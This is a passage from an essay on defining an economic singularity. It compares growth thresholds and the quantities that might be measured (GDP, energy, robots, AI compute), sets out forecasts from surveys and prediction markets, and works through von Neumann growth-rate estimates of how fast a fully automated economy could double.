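A single year of 35% growth is the clearest false positive. It passes the 130% rule but leaves the economy only about a third larger, and requiring the growth to last even two years would exclude it. Averaging over ten years is less reliable. If the economy grows 3% in each of the other nine years, the compound average is 5.8%, which fails, but the arithmetic average is 6.2%, which passes. Anyone writing a question about average growth therefore has to specify which average they mean.

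Ten years of 12% annual growth would triple the world economy and be by far the fastest decade of growth on record. It would still not meet a definition that requires 30% annual growth, however short the minimum duration.

Ten years of growth at exactly 30% would not meet Davidson's definition, which requires more than 30%, or the peak rule, which requires output to exceed 130%. The same series would pass under the Metaculus question about human-level AI, which uses the wording "at least". The wording of Christiano's test doesn't specify the result if a four-year doubling occurs but a one-year doubling never follows.

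The last series is the start of a curve that would reach infinity in year 40. It stops at year 37.5, after four doublings, and only the last doubling is faster than 30% a year. Output grows by a factor of 4.8 in its best decade, so the series fails the tenfold test. A definition meant to give early warning should include it, but one meant to identify a completed change probably shouldn't.

### China, post-war recovery and Guyana

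China's output grew by roughly 10% a year for three decades after 1980, doubling about every seven years. Three decades is long enough to meet any reasonable minimum duration, but a definition that requires 30% annual growth would exclude this case, as would one that counts only worldwide growth. World growth stayed below 5% in most of those years, because China was at first a small part of the world economy and was largely adopting methods that richer countries already used.

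Development economists call such cases takeoffs. Aizenman and Spiegel (2007), in *Takeoffs*, define a takeoff as a sustained period of high growth after stagnation, and they study a panel of 241 stagnations to find out what precedes one. Takeoffs are a normal part of economic history when the definition covers a single country and sets a modest growth threshold.

Economies can grow much faster when recovering from war. France's output rose by about half in 1946, well above a 30% threshold, but remained below its 1939 level, so the requirement that output exceed that of every earlier year excludes this case. Japan's growth of nine or ten percent a year in the 1960s meets that requirement, because Japan had already passed its pre-war peak, but falls short of the 30% threshold.

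Guyana is the hardest case to exclude, because its real output grew more than fivefold in the five years after it began producing oil at the end of 2019, or by about 40% a year. In most of those years, its output passed 130% of its earlier peak. It fails only the territory requirement, since it has fewer than a million people and produces about 0.02% of world output. Even at its fastest, it added only about a hundredth of a percentage point to world growth.

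A definition based on world growth can be slow to capture rapid growth in one country, however. Suppose a country with a quarter of world output starts growing at 30% a year while everyone else continues at 3%. World growth is about 10% in the first year. Ten years later the country is nearly 14 times as large and produces 77% of world output, but world growth is still only 24%. A definition that counted any country or group of countries above a minimum share of world output, such as a tenth, would cover this case at once and still exclude Guyana.

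### How long fast growth has to last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) defines a singularity hypothesis as one that names a quantity, claims that its growth will accelerate, and claims that this will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Growth has to continue until the discontinuity arrives, so a short burst of fast growth isn't enough. His quantity is the general intelligence of machines, and most of the advocates he discusses expect it to end up several orders of magnitude above the human level. Two of them set a minimum of two to three orders of magnitude, which is about seven to ten doublings.

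Thorstad's main worry is that fast growth often fades, as population growth did. He cites a projection that world population, which was 1.6 billion in 1900, will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. That would be fewer than three doublings in two centuries.

The best reply is that a discontinuity depends on total growth, which can be large even if fast growth is brief. If output doubled every two weeks, eight doublings would take 16 weeks and make the economy 256 times as large. A rule requiring several years of fast growth would exclude this case if growth then stopped. The effects can also outlast the growth. If output doubled every year for five years and then plateaued, the economy would remain 32 times its original size, which matches the world's proportional growth between 1900 and the 2010s.

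The amount of growth needed also depends on what is being measured. Thorstad notes that intelligence doubling every two years would take twenty years to grow a thousandfold, to illustrate why exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. Economic output growing at that rate would rise by 41% a year for two decades, far beyond anything in economic history. Thorstad distinguishes the claim he criticizes from weaker economic claims, which he considers highly contentious but worth serious attention.

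He is right that a definition needs some minimum duration, or the single year at 35% would count. But the minimum works better in doublings than in years. If growth had to stay at or above 30% a year for three doublings, the five yearly doublings and the decade at 30% would qualify, but the other three series would not. The choice of three is a judgement, and someone interested in Thorstad's kind of discontinuity could reasonably ask for ten. A higher minimum also makes a singularity less likely, so people who disagree about whether one will happen may only be using different minimums.

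### Is every threshold arbitrary?

If output doubles every 20 years, its rise from 1 to 2 has the same shape as its rise from 1,000 to 2,000, so no point on this exponential curve stands out as the start of a singularity. This is a good objection to defining a singularity by size, for example as an economy 100 times as large as today's. It doesn't apply in the same way to growth thresholds, because a steady exponential has the same growth rate at every date and is either always above a threshold or never above it. An economy can cross the threshold only if its growth rate changes.

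The threshold could also be 20% or 50%, but one reason to choose 30% is that it is well above ordinary variation. According to Manifold, the world economy's highest annual growth in modern times was about 6.6%, in 1964, so a one-year threshold of 7% might be met in an unusually good year. A 30% threshold avoids that risk unless the economy is recovering from a crash.

The historical reason for choosing 30% is weaker, because it depends on Davidson's choice to count in tenfold steps. In the series behind Davidson's report, growth first passed 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900, so the next step is 30%.

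A threshold can also come from a theory about what would drive growth. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) define a technological singularity as a state in which the economy and civilization no longer need human input. Their definition includes no growth rate, but they predict that growth could then rise towards the pace at which computing hardware accumulates, which they put at 20–30% a year. This supports a threshold in that range but makes 30% an awkward choice, because an economy that had automated all its work and grew at 25% would meet Cotra's standard but not Davidson's.

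A one-year doubling has a more practical justification. Suppose a factory takes two years to build. If the economy grows 3% a year, it will be 6% larger when the factory opens than when construction began. At 30% it will be 69% larger, and at 100% it will be four times as large. At 100% growth, plans based on the economy's current size are badly out of date before anyone finishes carrying them out.

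The exact threshold matters less if growth accelerates quickly. In the earlier power-law example with r = 2, the continuous growth rate passes 0.2 per year after 28.3 years and 0.693 (a one-year doubling) after 31.9 years, less than four years later. The choice of threshold matters much more if growth settles at a steady rate near it.

### What economists and forecasters expect

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. Respondents forecast average annual US GDP growth over the five years leading up to 2030 and the five years leading up to 2050. They first gave an overall forecast, then forecasts that assumed slow, moderate or rapid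 AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks.

The median overall forecasts of growth for the late 2040s ranged from 2.5% among economists to 3.0% among AI experts. Under rapid progress, they rose to 3.5% for economists, 4.0% for superforecasters, 4.5% for the public and 5.3% for AI experts. In that scenario, the median economist gave growth a 10% chance of exceeding 7%. Economists gave the rapid scenario a probability of 14%.

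These forecasts are hard to dismiss as a failure to think about AI. Davidson reported an earlier survey in which every expert thought it 90% likely that growth in output per person would average less than 5% a year until 2100. He gave it limited weight, partly because nobody had prompted the experts to consider advanced AI. Karger and colleagues described advanced AI in detail, and the economists' median forecast rose by one percentage point. They also found economists disagreed more about the economic effects of powerful AI than about how soon it would arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* summarises the economists' reasons for their forecasts, which include slow adoption, the years needed to build power plants and data centres, and the lack of precedent for sustained double-digit growth in a developed country.

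The survey provides less information about extreme outcomes, because it had no question about the probability of 30% growth and the combined distributions group together everything above 10%. Some AI experts forecast growth well above 10%. So did a superforecaster who writes at Bayesian Investor, who predicted that the United States economy would grow 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, which would make it about 260 times as large.

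Forecasting sites address the thresholds directly. The figures below date from 2025, except for the Caplan bet, which dates from 2024.

| Event | Forecast | Source |
|---|---|---|
| A four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling | 57% | Metaculus, 221 forecasters |
| A four-year doubling before 2050 | 43% | WilliamKiely's question, 92 forecasters |
| Ten-year average growth above 6% | Median date December 2052 | Metaculus, 36 forecasters |
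| Output above 130% of every earlier year | Median date January 2055 | Metaculus, 114 forecasters |
| The same, before 2043 | 16% | Metaculus on the Caplan bet, 37 forecasters |
| The same, before 2043 | 45% | Manifold, play money |
| The same, before 2035 | 25% | Manifold, play money |
| Growth of at least 30% in one of the 15 years after human-level AI | 58% | Metaculus, 174 forecasters |
| Tenfold growth in the ten years to 2035 | 10% | Manifold, play money |

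The two forecasts for 2043 differ by almost a factor of three, though they concern the same event. The individual percentages deserve little trust because the groups are small and nobody will know for many years who was right. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate about even odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century, and they are also cautious about their estimate.

Still, the gap between the sites and the economists is too wide for the wording to explain. Metaculus forecasters think growth of 30% in at least one year is more likely than not once human-level AI exists. The economists assumed AI better than people at most tasks by 2030 and still thought it unlikely that US growth in the late 2040s would average more than 7%. Fast growth is easier to achieve in a single year than as a five-year average, and the Metaculus forecast covers the world rather than the United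 States, but these differences are too small to account for the gap between 7% and 30%. People choose which Metaculus questions to answer, and those who answer questions about human-level AI may take explosive growth more seriously than other forecasters do.

Metaculus forecasters also expect a ten-year average above 6% only about two years before the first year in which output reaches 130% of the previous year's, although that growth rate, 30%, is five times as high. They seem to think that growth will either stay near its present rate or jump far above it, with little time in between. If they are right, choosing a 10% threshold instead of a 30% one would hardly change the date of a singularity, and the required duration would matter more. On Manifold, the chance of tenfold growth in the decade to 2035 is less than half the chance of a single year above the 130% level, partly because fast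 growth that began in 2033 would have too little time to multiply output by ten.

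## Which quantity has to double

Growth-rate definitions are usually based on GDP, physical output, energy use, the number of robots or computing capacity, which grow at very different speeds. Growth of 30% a year would be unprecedented for the world economy, but the world's AI computing capacity grows by that much every three or four months.

| Quantity, worldwide | Latest growth | Doubling time at that rate |
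|---|---|---|
| GDP, after inflation | A little over 3% in 2025 | 21 or 22 years |
| Physical output | No single figure | A few decades |
| Energy use | About 2% in 2024 | 35 years |
| Industrial robots in use | 9% in 2025 | 8 years |
| Humanoid robots shipped | 275–300% in the year to the first half of 2026 | 6 months |
| AI computing capacity | 160% in the year to mid-2026 | Just under 9 months |

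The GDP figure adjusts for price differences between countries. At market exchange rates, poorer, faster-growing countries carry less weight, and the doubling time is closer to 25 years. Physical output has no agreed unit, and Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, says only that it doubles every few decades.

### Robots and computing power

Counting robots is a direct way to measure how much physical work machines could do. Factories had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). Installations rose by 11% that year, and the federation's forecasts imply growth of about 7% a year between 2026 and 2029.

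Shipments of humanoid robots are growing far faster, from a tiny base. Counterpoint Research, a market-research firm, counted more than 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly 300% more than a year earlier (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026). A rival firm counted 19,100, up from 5,100 a year earlier (WAM, *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says*, 2026). The robotics federation, however, counted only about 7,000 sold in all of 2025, excluding consumer and military models. Many of those 7,000 did no productive work, because research institutions and companies had bought them to study or to collect data for training AI (The Straits Times, *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*, 2026).

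Even an accurate count of humanoid robots could leave out most of the automation. Binder expects an automated economy to rely on factory arms, self-driving excavators and cranes, and many other machines that don't look like people.

AI computing capacity is the hard case for growth-rate definitions because it already meets most of their thresholds. According to *AI chips*, a collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, the capacity of the chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. That pace has held since 2024, long enough for more than three doublings. The singularity would already have happened under a definition that required AI computing capacity to grow by at least 30% a year for three doublings.

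Few people would accept that conclusion on those grounds alone. Computing power doubled about 33 times in the fifty years of Moore's Law that Felten describes, while the world economy kept growing at a few percent a year. Chips are also an input. Their capacity limits how much computation people can do, but that capacity is the same whether the chips are used to design medicines, used to generate advertisements or left idle. Like Guyana's oil boom, the chip boom is concentrated in a small part of the world economy.

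The growth rate also depends on what counts as capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* measures capacity by the peak number of 8-bit operations (a low-precision kind of arithmetic common in AI) that chips can perform, expressed as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. By that measure, capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. But running AI agents also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. When Epoch AI included those factors, it found that capacity for running agents had grown 4.6-fold, doubling about every five and a half months.

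Counting chips would give a third answer. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, the number of AI chips Broadcom shipped rose by about 65%, while their combined computing power doubled. Measuring electrical power would give a fourth. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power grew about fourfold, because newer hardware does more computation per watt.

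Growth in computing capacity has slowed, too. Quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023, which means they doubled in less than five months. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

### How statisticians build real GDP

GDP is the market value of what an economy produces for final use, which includes investment in new machines and buildings as well as consumption. Real GDP removes the effect of price changes. Since nobody can add tonnes of steel to haircuts, statisticians weight the growth of each product by its share of spending. In continuous growth rates,

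g = s₁g₁ + s₂g₂ + …,

where each s is a product's share of spending and each g on the right is the growth rate of its quantity. The shares change over time, and statisticians keep updating them.

Suppose machine output doubles every year, a continuous rate of 0.693, and everything else grows by 2%, a rate of 0.020. If machines have a share s of spending, then

g = 0.693s + 0.020(1 − s).

Growth of 30% a year is a continuous rate of 0.262, so s, machines' share of all spending, has to stay at about 0.36. If the share is 5%, g is 0.053 and measured GDP grows by about 5.5% a year, even though machine output is still doubling.

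Keeping a 36% share may be difficult. Buyers have to buy twice as many machines every year, and they will usually do so only at lower prices. For the share to stay constant, the price of machines has to fall by exactly 49% a year relative to everything else. If it falls by 60% instead, people buy more machines each year but spend a smaller share of their money on them.

| Year | Machine output | Machines' share of spending | Measured GDP growth |
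|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 36% | 30% |
| 5 | 32 | 14% | 12% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5% | 5% |

Machine output grows about a thousandfold in this decade, but GDP growth falls by more than four-fifths. Farming changed in a similar way, more slowly. Rich countries produce far more food than they did two centuries ago, but food is a much smaller share of their spending.

A smaller fall in price has the opposite effect. If machines start with a 5% share and their relative price falls by only 30% a year, their share reaches 56% after ten years and GDP grows by 48%. So the same doubling of machine output can produce ordinary GDP growth or explosive growth, depending on how much more people buy as prices fall. (Whether scarce human work would also slow the machines themselves is a separate question; here their output doubles regardless.)

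The formula explains why the chip boom has had a modest effect on total output. If AI computing capacity had a 1% share of spending and everything else grew by 2%, 160% growth in capacity would raise GDP growth to only 3%. Elon Musk has speculated that triple-digit growth is possible within about five years, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026). By the same formula, if machine output doubled every year and the rest of the economy grew slowly, GDP could grow by 100% only if nearly all spending went to machine output.

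Official methods also differ. The United States averages growth measured at the earlier period's prices with growth measured at the later period's, which gives very nearly 30% in the first example. Many European countries value each year's output at the previous year's prices. The same economy would grow by 37% under that method, because it values the new machines at last year's higher price. The two methods rarely differ by much at today's growth rates, but a definition with a 30% threshold would have to specify which one to use.

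### Physical output and energy

Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, avoids these problems by not converting physical output into GDP. He uses official accounts of what each industry buys from the others to estimate how quickly a fully automated economy could produce more of everything it uses. He argues that converting to GDP relies on prices, which would lose their meaning if machines made everything, including more machines, and goods became exponentially cheap. He also thinks physical output is a better guide to what is at stake, since military power, jobs and material abundance depend on how much gets built, whatever it sells for.

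The first reason is strong, because GDP growth of 5% would poorly describe the economy in the table above, which has a thousand times as many machines. But adding up physical output still requires weights if some kinds of output grow faster than others. The weights stop mattering only when every industry grows at the same rate, because the total then doubles whatever prices are used. That is true of the steady state Binder calculates, but not of the years before it. In his model of the transition, output of machinery and metals doubles within months while electricity generation takes about four years to double, so no single date marks the doubling of the whole economy.

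For that period he treats energy production as probably the best single proxy for the economy's size. Making anything takes energy, so industry can't grow faster than energy production for long. Energy production is also the slowest to expand of the industries that rapid growth depends on, so by the time it has doubled, the others probably have too. And because a joule is the same everywhere, comparing countries' energy production requires no exchange rates or price indices.

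The main weakness of energy use as a measure is that efficiency changes. World energy use grows more slowly than GDP, and at the rates in the first table it would rise by only about half while GDP doubled. Switching from fuel to electricity widens this gap, because an electric motor needs roughly a third of the energy that a combustion engine burns to do the same work. If an industry electrified all its engines while doubling its output, its energy use would fall by about a third. Anyone using energy to detect fast growth during such a switch would have to count useful work instead of the heat content of fuel, and useful work is harder to measure.

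Energy use can also rise with little increase in useful output. An inefficient data centre uses more energy than an efficient one that does the same computing. Over one or two doublings, changes in efficiency could therefore hide a boom or imitate part of one. They matter less over ten, since efficiency would have to change about a thousandfold to offset ten doublings.

### Machines that build machines

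Suppose an economy spends 80 on consumption and 20 on machines. Consumption stays the same, investment in machines doubles every year, and prices don't change. Total output rises from 100 to 120, then 160, then 240, so it grows by 20%, 33% and 50%. Growth passes the threshold for explosive growth in the second year. GDP includes all of this growth because investment counts as final output, but a measure of consumption would show none.

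One can reasonably argue that only the second measure describes growth, because people build machines to get something from them eventually. If a factory only ever makes parts for other factories, its output is a cost with no return, and an economy full of such factories produces a lot without being rich. A related objection is that as long as people own the machines and decide what to make, somebody has to want the products, and few people want a new car every week.

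The demand objection applies more to the number of doublings than to their speed, and the limit may be some way off. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, which is over three doublings. He also points out that investment and consumption can grow together. In his model, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months, and so would the goods and services people receive. He expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output anyway, to keep up with one another.

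But competition doesn't resolve the complaint about value. Two states that doubled their drone stocks every year would have enormous physical growth, but their citizens might be worse off for it. Binder himself worries that governments with automated industries would no longer need their people as taxpayers or soldiers.

Machine-only output should count if a singularity means drastic change, because a thousandfold increase in factories and weapons would transform the world even if living standards stood still. A definition meant to support the claim that people will become rich should exclude it. Writers who use physical output to argue that a singularity is feasible therefore need a separate argument about consumption before they promise abundance.

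### New and better goods

Value to people is hard to measure even in ordinary times. In 2001 Ray Kurzweil argued that accelerating technology would let the US economy grow by more than 3.5% a year. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, growth exceeded that rate in only two years from 2002 to 2024, one at the start of the housing bubble and the other during the recovery from the pandemic recession.

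Kurzweil later argued that GDP leaves out most of what information technology provides. In 1963 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology bought an IBM computer for $3.1 million, or $30 million in 2023 dollars. A modern smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times as powerful, yet it adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP. A given amount of computing has become something like ten billion times cheaper.

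He is right about GDP at current prices. Real GDP captures some of the improvement as extra output, because US statisticians adjust computer prices for quality. But they can't make that comparison for a new kind of product, which has no earlier version. Even with a perfect adjustment, a ten-billion-fold improvement in computing wouldn't produce explosive growth in real GDP, because computing is weighted by its small share of spending.

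Free products are a bigger gap in measured output. Kurzweil values them by the time people spend on them. Social media brought in about $36 billion of advertising revenue in the United States in 2019, but his method puts the benefit to users at more than $1 trillion. The Foundation for American Innovation doubts that academic or government economists take this method seriously. It suggests a simpler explanation for the missing growth, which is that each further improvement in computing is worth less to people than the last.

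Even if Kurzweil's figure is correct, unmeasured value on this scale couldn't hide annual growth of 30%. A trillion dollars was about 5% of US GDP in 2019. If that benefit built up over 15 years, counting it would have added about a third of a percentage point to annual growth.

Advanced AI could make the gap much wider. If a program did a year of expert work for a few dollars, its customers might benefit enormously while GDP barely moved. Erdil and Besiroglu assume that statistical agencies will measure new products as well as the best agencies do today, but even today's best methods give cheap products little weight. That low weight is appropriate for some purposes. For example, growth that never reaches GDP won't pay off public debt, because governments can tax transactions but not the pleasure of using a free app.

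### Which thresholds are easier to meet and to check

The threshold is easiest to meet for AI computing capacity, which has already passed it. Shipments of humanoid robots are also growing fast enough, but the number of industrial robots, now 5 million, is not. Physical output comes next, because machines that get cheaper count for less in GDP but not in physical output. The threshold is harder to meet for GDP if prices collapse, and harder still for consumption if owners reinvest most of what they produce. Energy use would probably pass the threshold late, because power plants take so much capital to build.

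The quantities rank differently by how easy they are to check. Energy is the easiest, as long as the definition fixes how to compare fuel with electricity. Almost every country publishes official GDP statistics, but the result depends on the choice of index and on how well statisticians handle new products. Epoch AI has to piece together estimates of computing capacity from financial reports and company disclosures. Robot counts depend on what qualifies as a robot.

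Physical output is the hardest quantity to measure promptly. The latest detailed US accounts that Binder could use cover 2017, because such accounts take years to compile. If an economy doubled every year, nine-year-old accounts would describe an economy about 500 times smaller than the current one.

GDP is still a sensible main quantity for a definition of economic change, but it works better alongside energy use. If energy use doubled within a year or two while GDP grew slowly, the most likely explanation would be an industrial boom in goods that had become very cheap. If GDP grew by 30% a year while energy use hardly changed, anyone applying the definition should check for large gains in efficiency, a boom in services, or a mistake in the price index.

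## How fast a fully automated economy could reproduce itself

A factory can make equipment for another factory, but it can't make the people to staff it. If owners kept adding machines while the workforce stayed the same size, some of the new machines would stand idle and the rest would add less and less. Economists often represent this with the Cobb–Douglas production function,

Y = K^(1/3) L^(2/3),

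where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings and other lasting equipment) and L is labour. Doubling K alone raises Y by 26%. Ten doublings of K, a thousandfold increase, raise Y only tenfold. Wear and tear grows in step with K, though, so replacing old machines eventually takes up everything the economy sets aside for investment, and capital stops growing. The United States is already some way towards that point. It consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, according to Binder, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

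Full automation lets factories make labour as well as machines. If an economy doubles its machines and its machine workers together, output doubles too, and the next doubling need not take any longer. *Taking AGI literally bananas* (2026) applies the Cobb–Douglas formula to an American workforce that doubles every year because the number of AI workers does. It estimates that output would initially grow by a third a year, but the formula gives 59% when labour's exponent is two-thirds. The extra output then pays for more capital, and the whole economy is soon doubling roughly every year.

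That calculation assumes that the number of AI workers doubles every year. Whether an economy could build machines of every kind that fast depends on how much steel, electricity, machinery and construction it takes to produce more of each. If the automated workers also improved technology, growth would accelerate, as Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* explains. The main calculations below leave out such improvements and estimate how fast an economy could copy itself using existing methods.

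### The von Neumann growth rate

The von Neumann growth rate is the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output and doesn't change its production methods. John von Neumann worked out the theory in a 1937 paper in German, translated in 1945 as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*.

With only one good, the rate takes one line to find. Suppose that making each unit uses up a units of the good and wears out d units of capital, and that b units of capital have to be in place for each unit of yearly output. Every unit produced leaves 1 − a − d to invest. Growing at rate g takes gb units of new capital, so

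g = (1 − a − d)/b.

A real economy has hundreds of goods, each of which goes into making others. Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. Table A gives the goods that each industry uses up per unit of output, table D gives the capital it wears out, and table B gives the capital it has to hold. Total output then has to satisfy

x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here Ax is the inputs used up in the year, Dx is the replacement of worn-out capital, and Bx is the whole capital stock. If every industry grows at rate g, the capital stock must also grow at g, which takes gBx of new capital a year. The equation leaves no output for households.

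Both g and x are unknown. Rearranging gives

(I − A − D)⁻¹Bx = (1/g)x,

where I is the identity matrix. Mathematicians call this an eigenvalue problem. If the industries all depend on one another, a theorem of Perron and Frobenius guarantees exactly one solution with a positive output of every good. The solution gives the growth rate and also the only mix of industries that can sustain it. An economy with too few steel mills for its machine shops has to correct the imbalance before it can grow steadily at this rate.

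### A two-good example

A hypothetical economy makes only energy and machines. Making a unit of energy uses up 0.1 units of energy and 0.1 machines. Making a machine uses up 0.3 units of energy and 0.2 machines. The energy industry also needs 1.5 machines in place for each unit it produces per year, and the machine industry needs 0.5. For now, nothing wears out.

Energy is useful here only as an input, so the economy should make exactly as much as it uses. If x_E is energy output and x_M is machine output, then x_E = 0.1x_E + 0.3x_M, so x_M is three times x_E. The table shows an economy in those proportions.

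| Per year | Energy industry | Machine industry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 energy | 300 machines | |
| Energy used up | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Machines used up | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Machines held as capital | 150 | 150 | 300 |

Of the 300 machines made in a year, 70 go into current production, which leaves 230 to add to the capital stock of 300. The stock can therefore grow at a rate of 230/300, or 0.77 per year, and the economy doubles in 0.9 years.

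Suppose energy needs three times as much capital, or 4.5 machines per unit. The energy industry then holds 450 machines and the economy holds 600. The surplus is still 230, so growth falls to 0.38 per year and the doubling time rises to 1.8 years. How much a change like this slows growth depends on the industry's share of capital, and energy held half of the capital before the change, though it makes up only a quarter of the units produced.

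If a tenth of the machines wore out each year, 30 of the original 230 spare machines would be needed as replacements, and growth would fall from 0.77 to 0.67 per year. Longer running hours would raise growth. If every machine did twice as much work in a year, the economy would need only 150 of them for the same output. Ignoring wear, it would then grow at 1.53 per year and double in about five months.

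### An estimate for the United States

Binder made this calculation for the United States in a 2026 series of essays, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He used the official input-output tables for 2017, which track 402 industries, and kept the 398 that the tables list both as products and as industries. Companion accounts divide the equipment and buildings each industry owns into about 60 categories, and he traced each category to the industry that makes it. He added about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants, because private industry depends on them, which brought the total capital stock to about $34 trillion.

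Binder first assumes that labour is free. If plants run as they do now, the von Neumann growth rate is 0.61 per year, which means the economy doubles in 1.1 years. Most plants could produce more with the same equipment, so he repeated the calculation for three higher levels of use. "Full production" means no idle machines during existing shifts. "Emergency" means round-the-clock operation as in wartime, with realistic pauses for maintenance and cooling. At the highest level, every plant runs all 168 hours of the week, which he considers a theoretical maximum. He expects an automated economy to fall between the emergency level and this maximum.

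Robots and computers cost money, so he then added them as goods that the economy has to produce. His central estimate for a humanoid robot body is $30,000, since he reasons that it needs much the same parts as a car. Today's robots often cost more than $100,000, but manufacturers make them in small numbers, and Unitree already sells a child-sized model for about $13,500. A $30,000 robot that worked nearly all 8,760 hours of the year in place of people paid $30 an hour would do about $260,000 worth of work, so it would pay for itself in six weeks.

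The computing estimate is less certain because it relies on Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10^15 operations per second are probably enough to match a human brain. A server with eight AI chips delivers about 30 times that and costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre. Since people work about 2,000 hours a year, one server running around the clock could replace about 130 of them. At $70,000 a year per worker, it would earn back its cost in under three weeks.

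The table gives continuous growth rates per year, with doubling times in brackets.

| How plants run | Free labour | Central costs | Robots and computing ten times as costly |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Full production | 0.77 (0.90 years) | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
| Emergency | 0.85 (0.82 years) | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
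| 168 hours a week | 1.38 (0.50 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 year) |

At central cost estimates, replacing workers hardly slows growth, because robots and data centres together make up only about 2% of the fast-growing economy's output. Construction makes up about 20% and machinery 17%, compared with 5% and 1% of the American economy today. A tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would reduce growth by about 40% according to Binder's own figures, although his later article claims the effect would not be significant. Even then, the economy would double in a year and a half at the emergency level.

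The tenfold test also doesn't cover all the uncertainty about computing, since Carlsmith's plausible range spans a factor of 10,000. When a reader raised this kind of problem, Binder agreed that a thousandfold increase in computing costs could slow growth a lot, but he expected any slowdown to be brief because the cost of running AI keeps falling.

Growth depends less on how machines wear out. Official depreciation rates are based on age, so using them assumes that a machine running day and night wears out no faster than one running a single shift. If wear instead rose in proportion to use, growth would be about 0.025 lower at the emergency level and about 0.09 lower at 168 hours a week.

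### Depletion, delays and other countries

Binder next doubled the capital needed for mining, oil and gas, to allow for costlier raw materials. He then added an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings, because new capital takes time to put to work.

| Costs included so far | Emergency | 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Central robot and computing costs | 0.79 | 1.26 |
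| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction lags | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time with everything included | 14 months | 9 months |

Rates of 0.59 and 0.95 mean growth of 80% and 159% a year, and they would hold only if nobody consumed any of the output. Half of either rate would still count as explosive growth.

The allowance for energy looks too small, however. Binder intends the doubled capital requirement to cover both poorer ores and a switch from fossil fuels to a grid that needs more capital. But when he replaced fossil fuels explicitly, using projected costs for 2030, growth at the emergency level fell from 0.79 to 0.50 with nuclear power and to 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. At those rates, the economy would double in 17 and 18 months respectively, before any construction lag. The range of 9 to 14 months therefore describes an economy that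 still burns a lot of fossil fuel. Binder says in a later article that an economy that gave up fossil fuel would double in closer to two years than one.

The results might also have reflected something peculiar to American industry or statistics, so Binder ran a simpler version for 18 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. This version had 45 industries and free labour. He excluded Ireland and Britain. Multinational companies book profits in Ireland that they earn elsewhere, which makes its industry look far more productive than it is, and the British capital figures appear to be faulty. The other 16 countries averaged 0.54, a doubling in 1.3 years. The American result in this version was the same.

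The check shows that a doubling time of one or two years is not unique to the United States. It also gives some idea of the margin of error. Germany's rate comes out at 0.39 and France's at 0.68, and it is hard to believe that French industry could copy itself 70% faster than German industry. Some of the difference probably comes from how the two countries value their capital. Binder left out China because he could not find reliable data, but he expects its rate to be somewhat higher because its industry uses more labour.

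### Production methods for an economy with cheap labour

All these figures are calculated as if a robot economy would use the same methods as American companies did in 2017. Those companies had expensive workers and could borrow cheaply, so they bought durable machines that save labour. In an automated economy, labour would cost very little and capital tied up for a year could otherwise have doubled, so the incentives would be reversed. In the third part of the series, Binder therefore looks for existing or past methods that better suit those conditions. His central estimate is a growth rate of between 1 and 2 per year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

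He is most confident about removing things that are needed only for human workers. Robots don't need offices, locker rooms or payroll departments, and an automated excavator doesn't need a cab. He also shortens construction times to the fastest that builders have achieved. These two changes alone raise the rate from 0.68 to 0.88.

He is less sure of three further changes:

- Average plants could catch up with the best. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from its inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes that automation could close about a third of the gap.
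- Builders could make equipment cheaper and less durable. If the economy doubled every year, it would grow a billionfold during the life of a 30-year machine, so almost all of the machine's working life would come when it was a negligible part of the capital stock.
- Companies could use more labour and less machinery, because robots and computing would cost about 8% of today's wages for the same work.

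Together, these changes bring the rate to between 1.28 and 1.41. The higher figure depends on how much cheaper each kind of equipment could become. For this, Binder used estimates from the AI model Claude that were not based on engineering data.

Old input-output tables provide better evidence. Assuming free labour, the von Neumann growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947. Progress in manufacturing mostly meant replacing workers with more and better machines, which raised output per worker but also raised the capital needed per unit of output. This made sense while workers were expensive. If labour were nearly free, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery could be a better investment than a modern mill with five workers and much more machinery.

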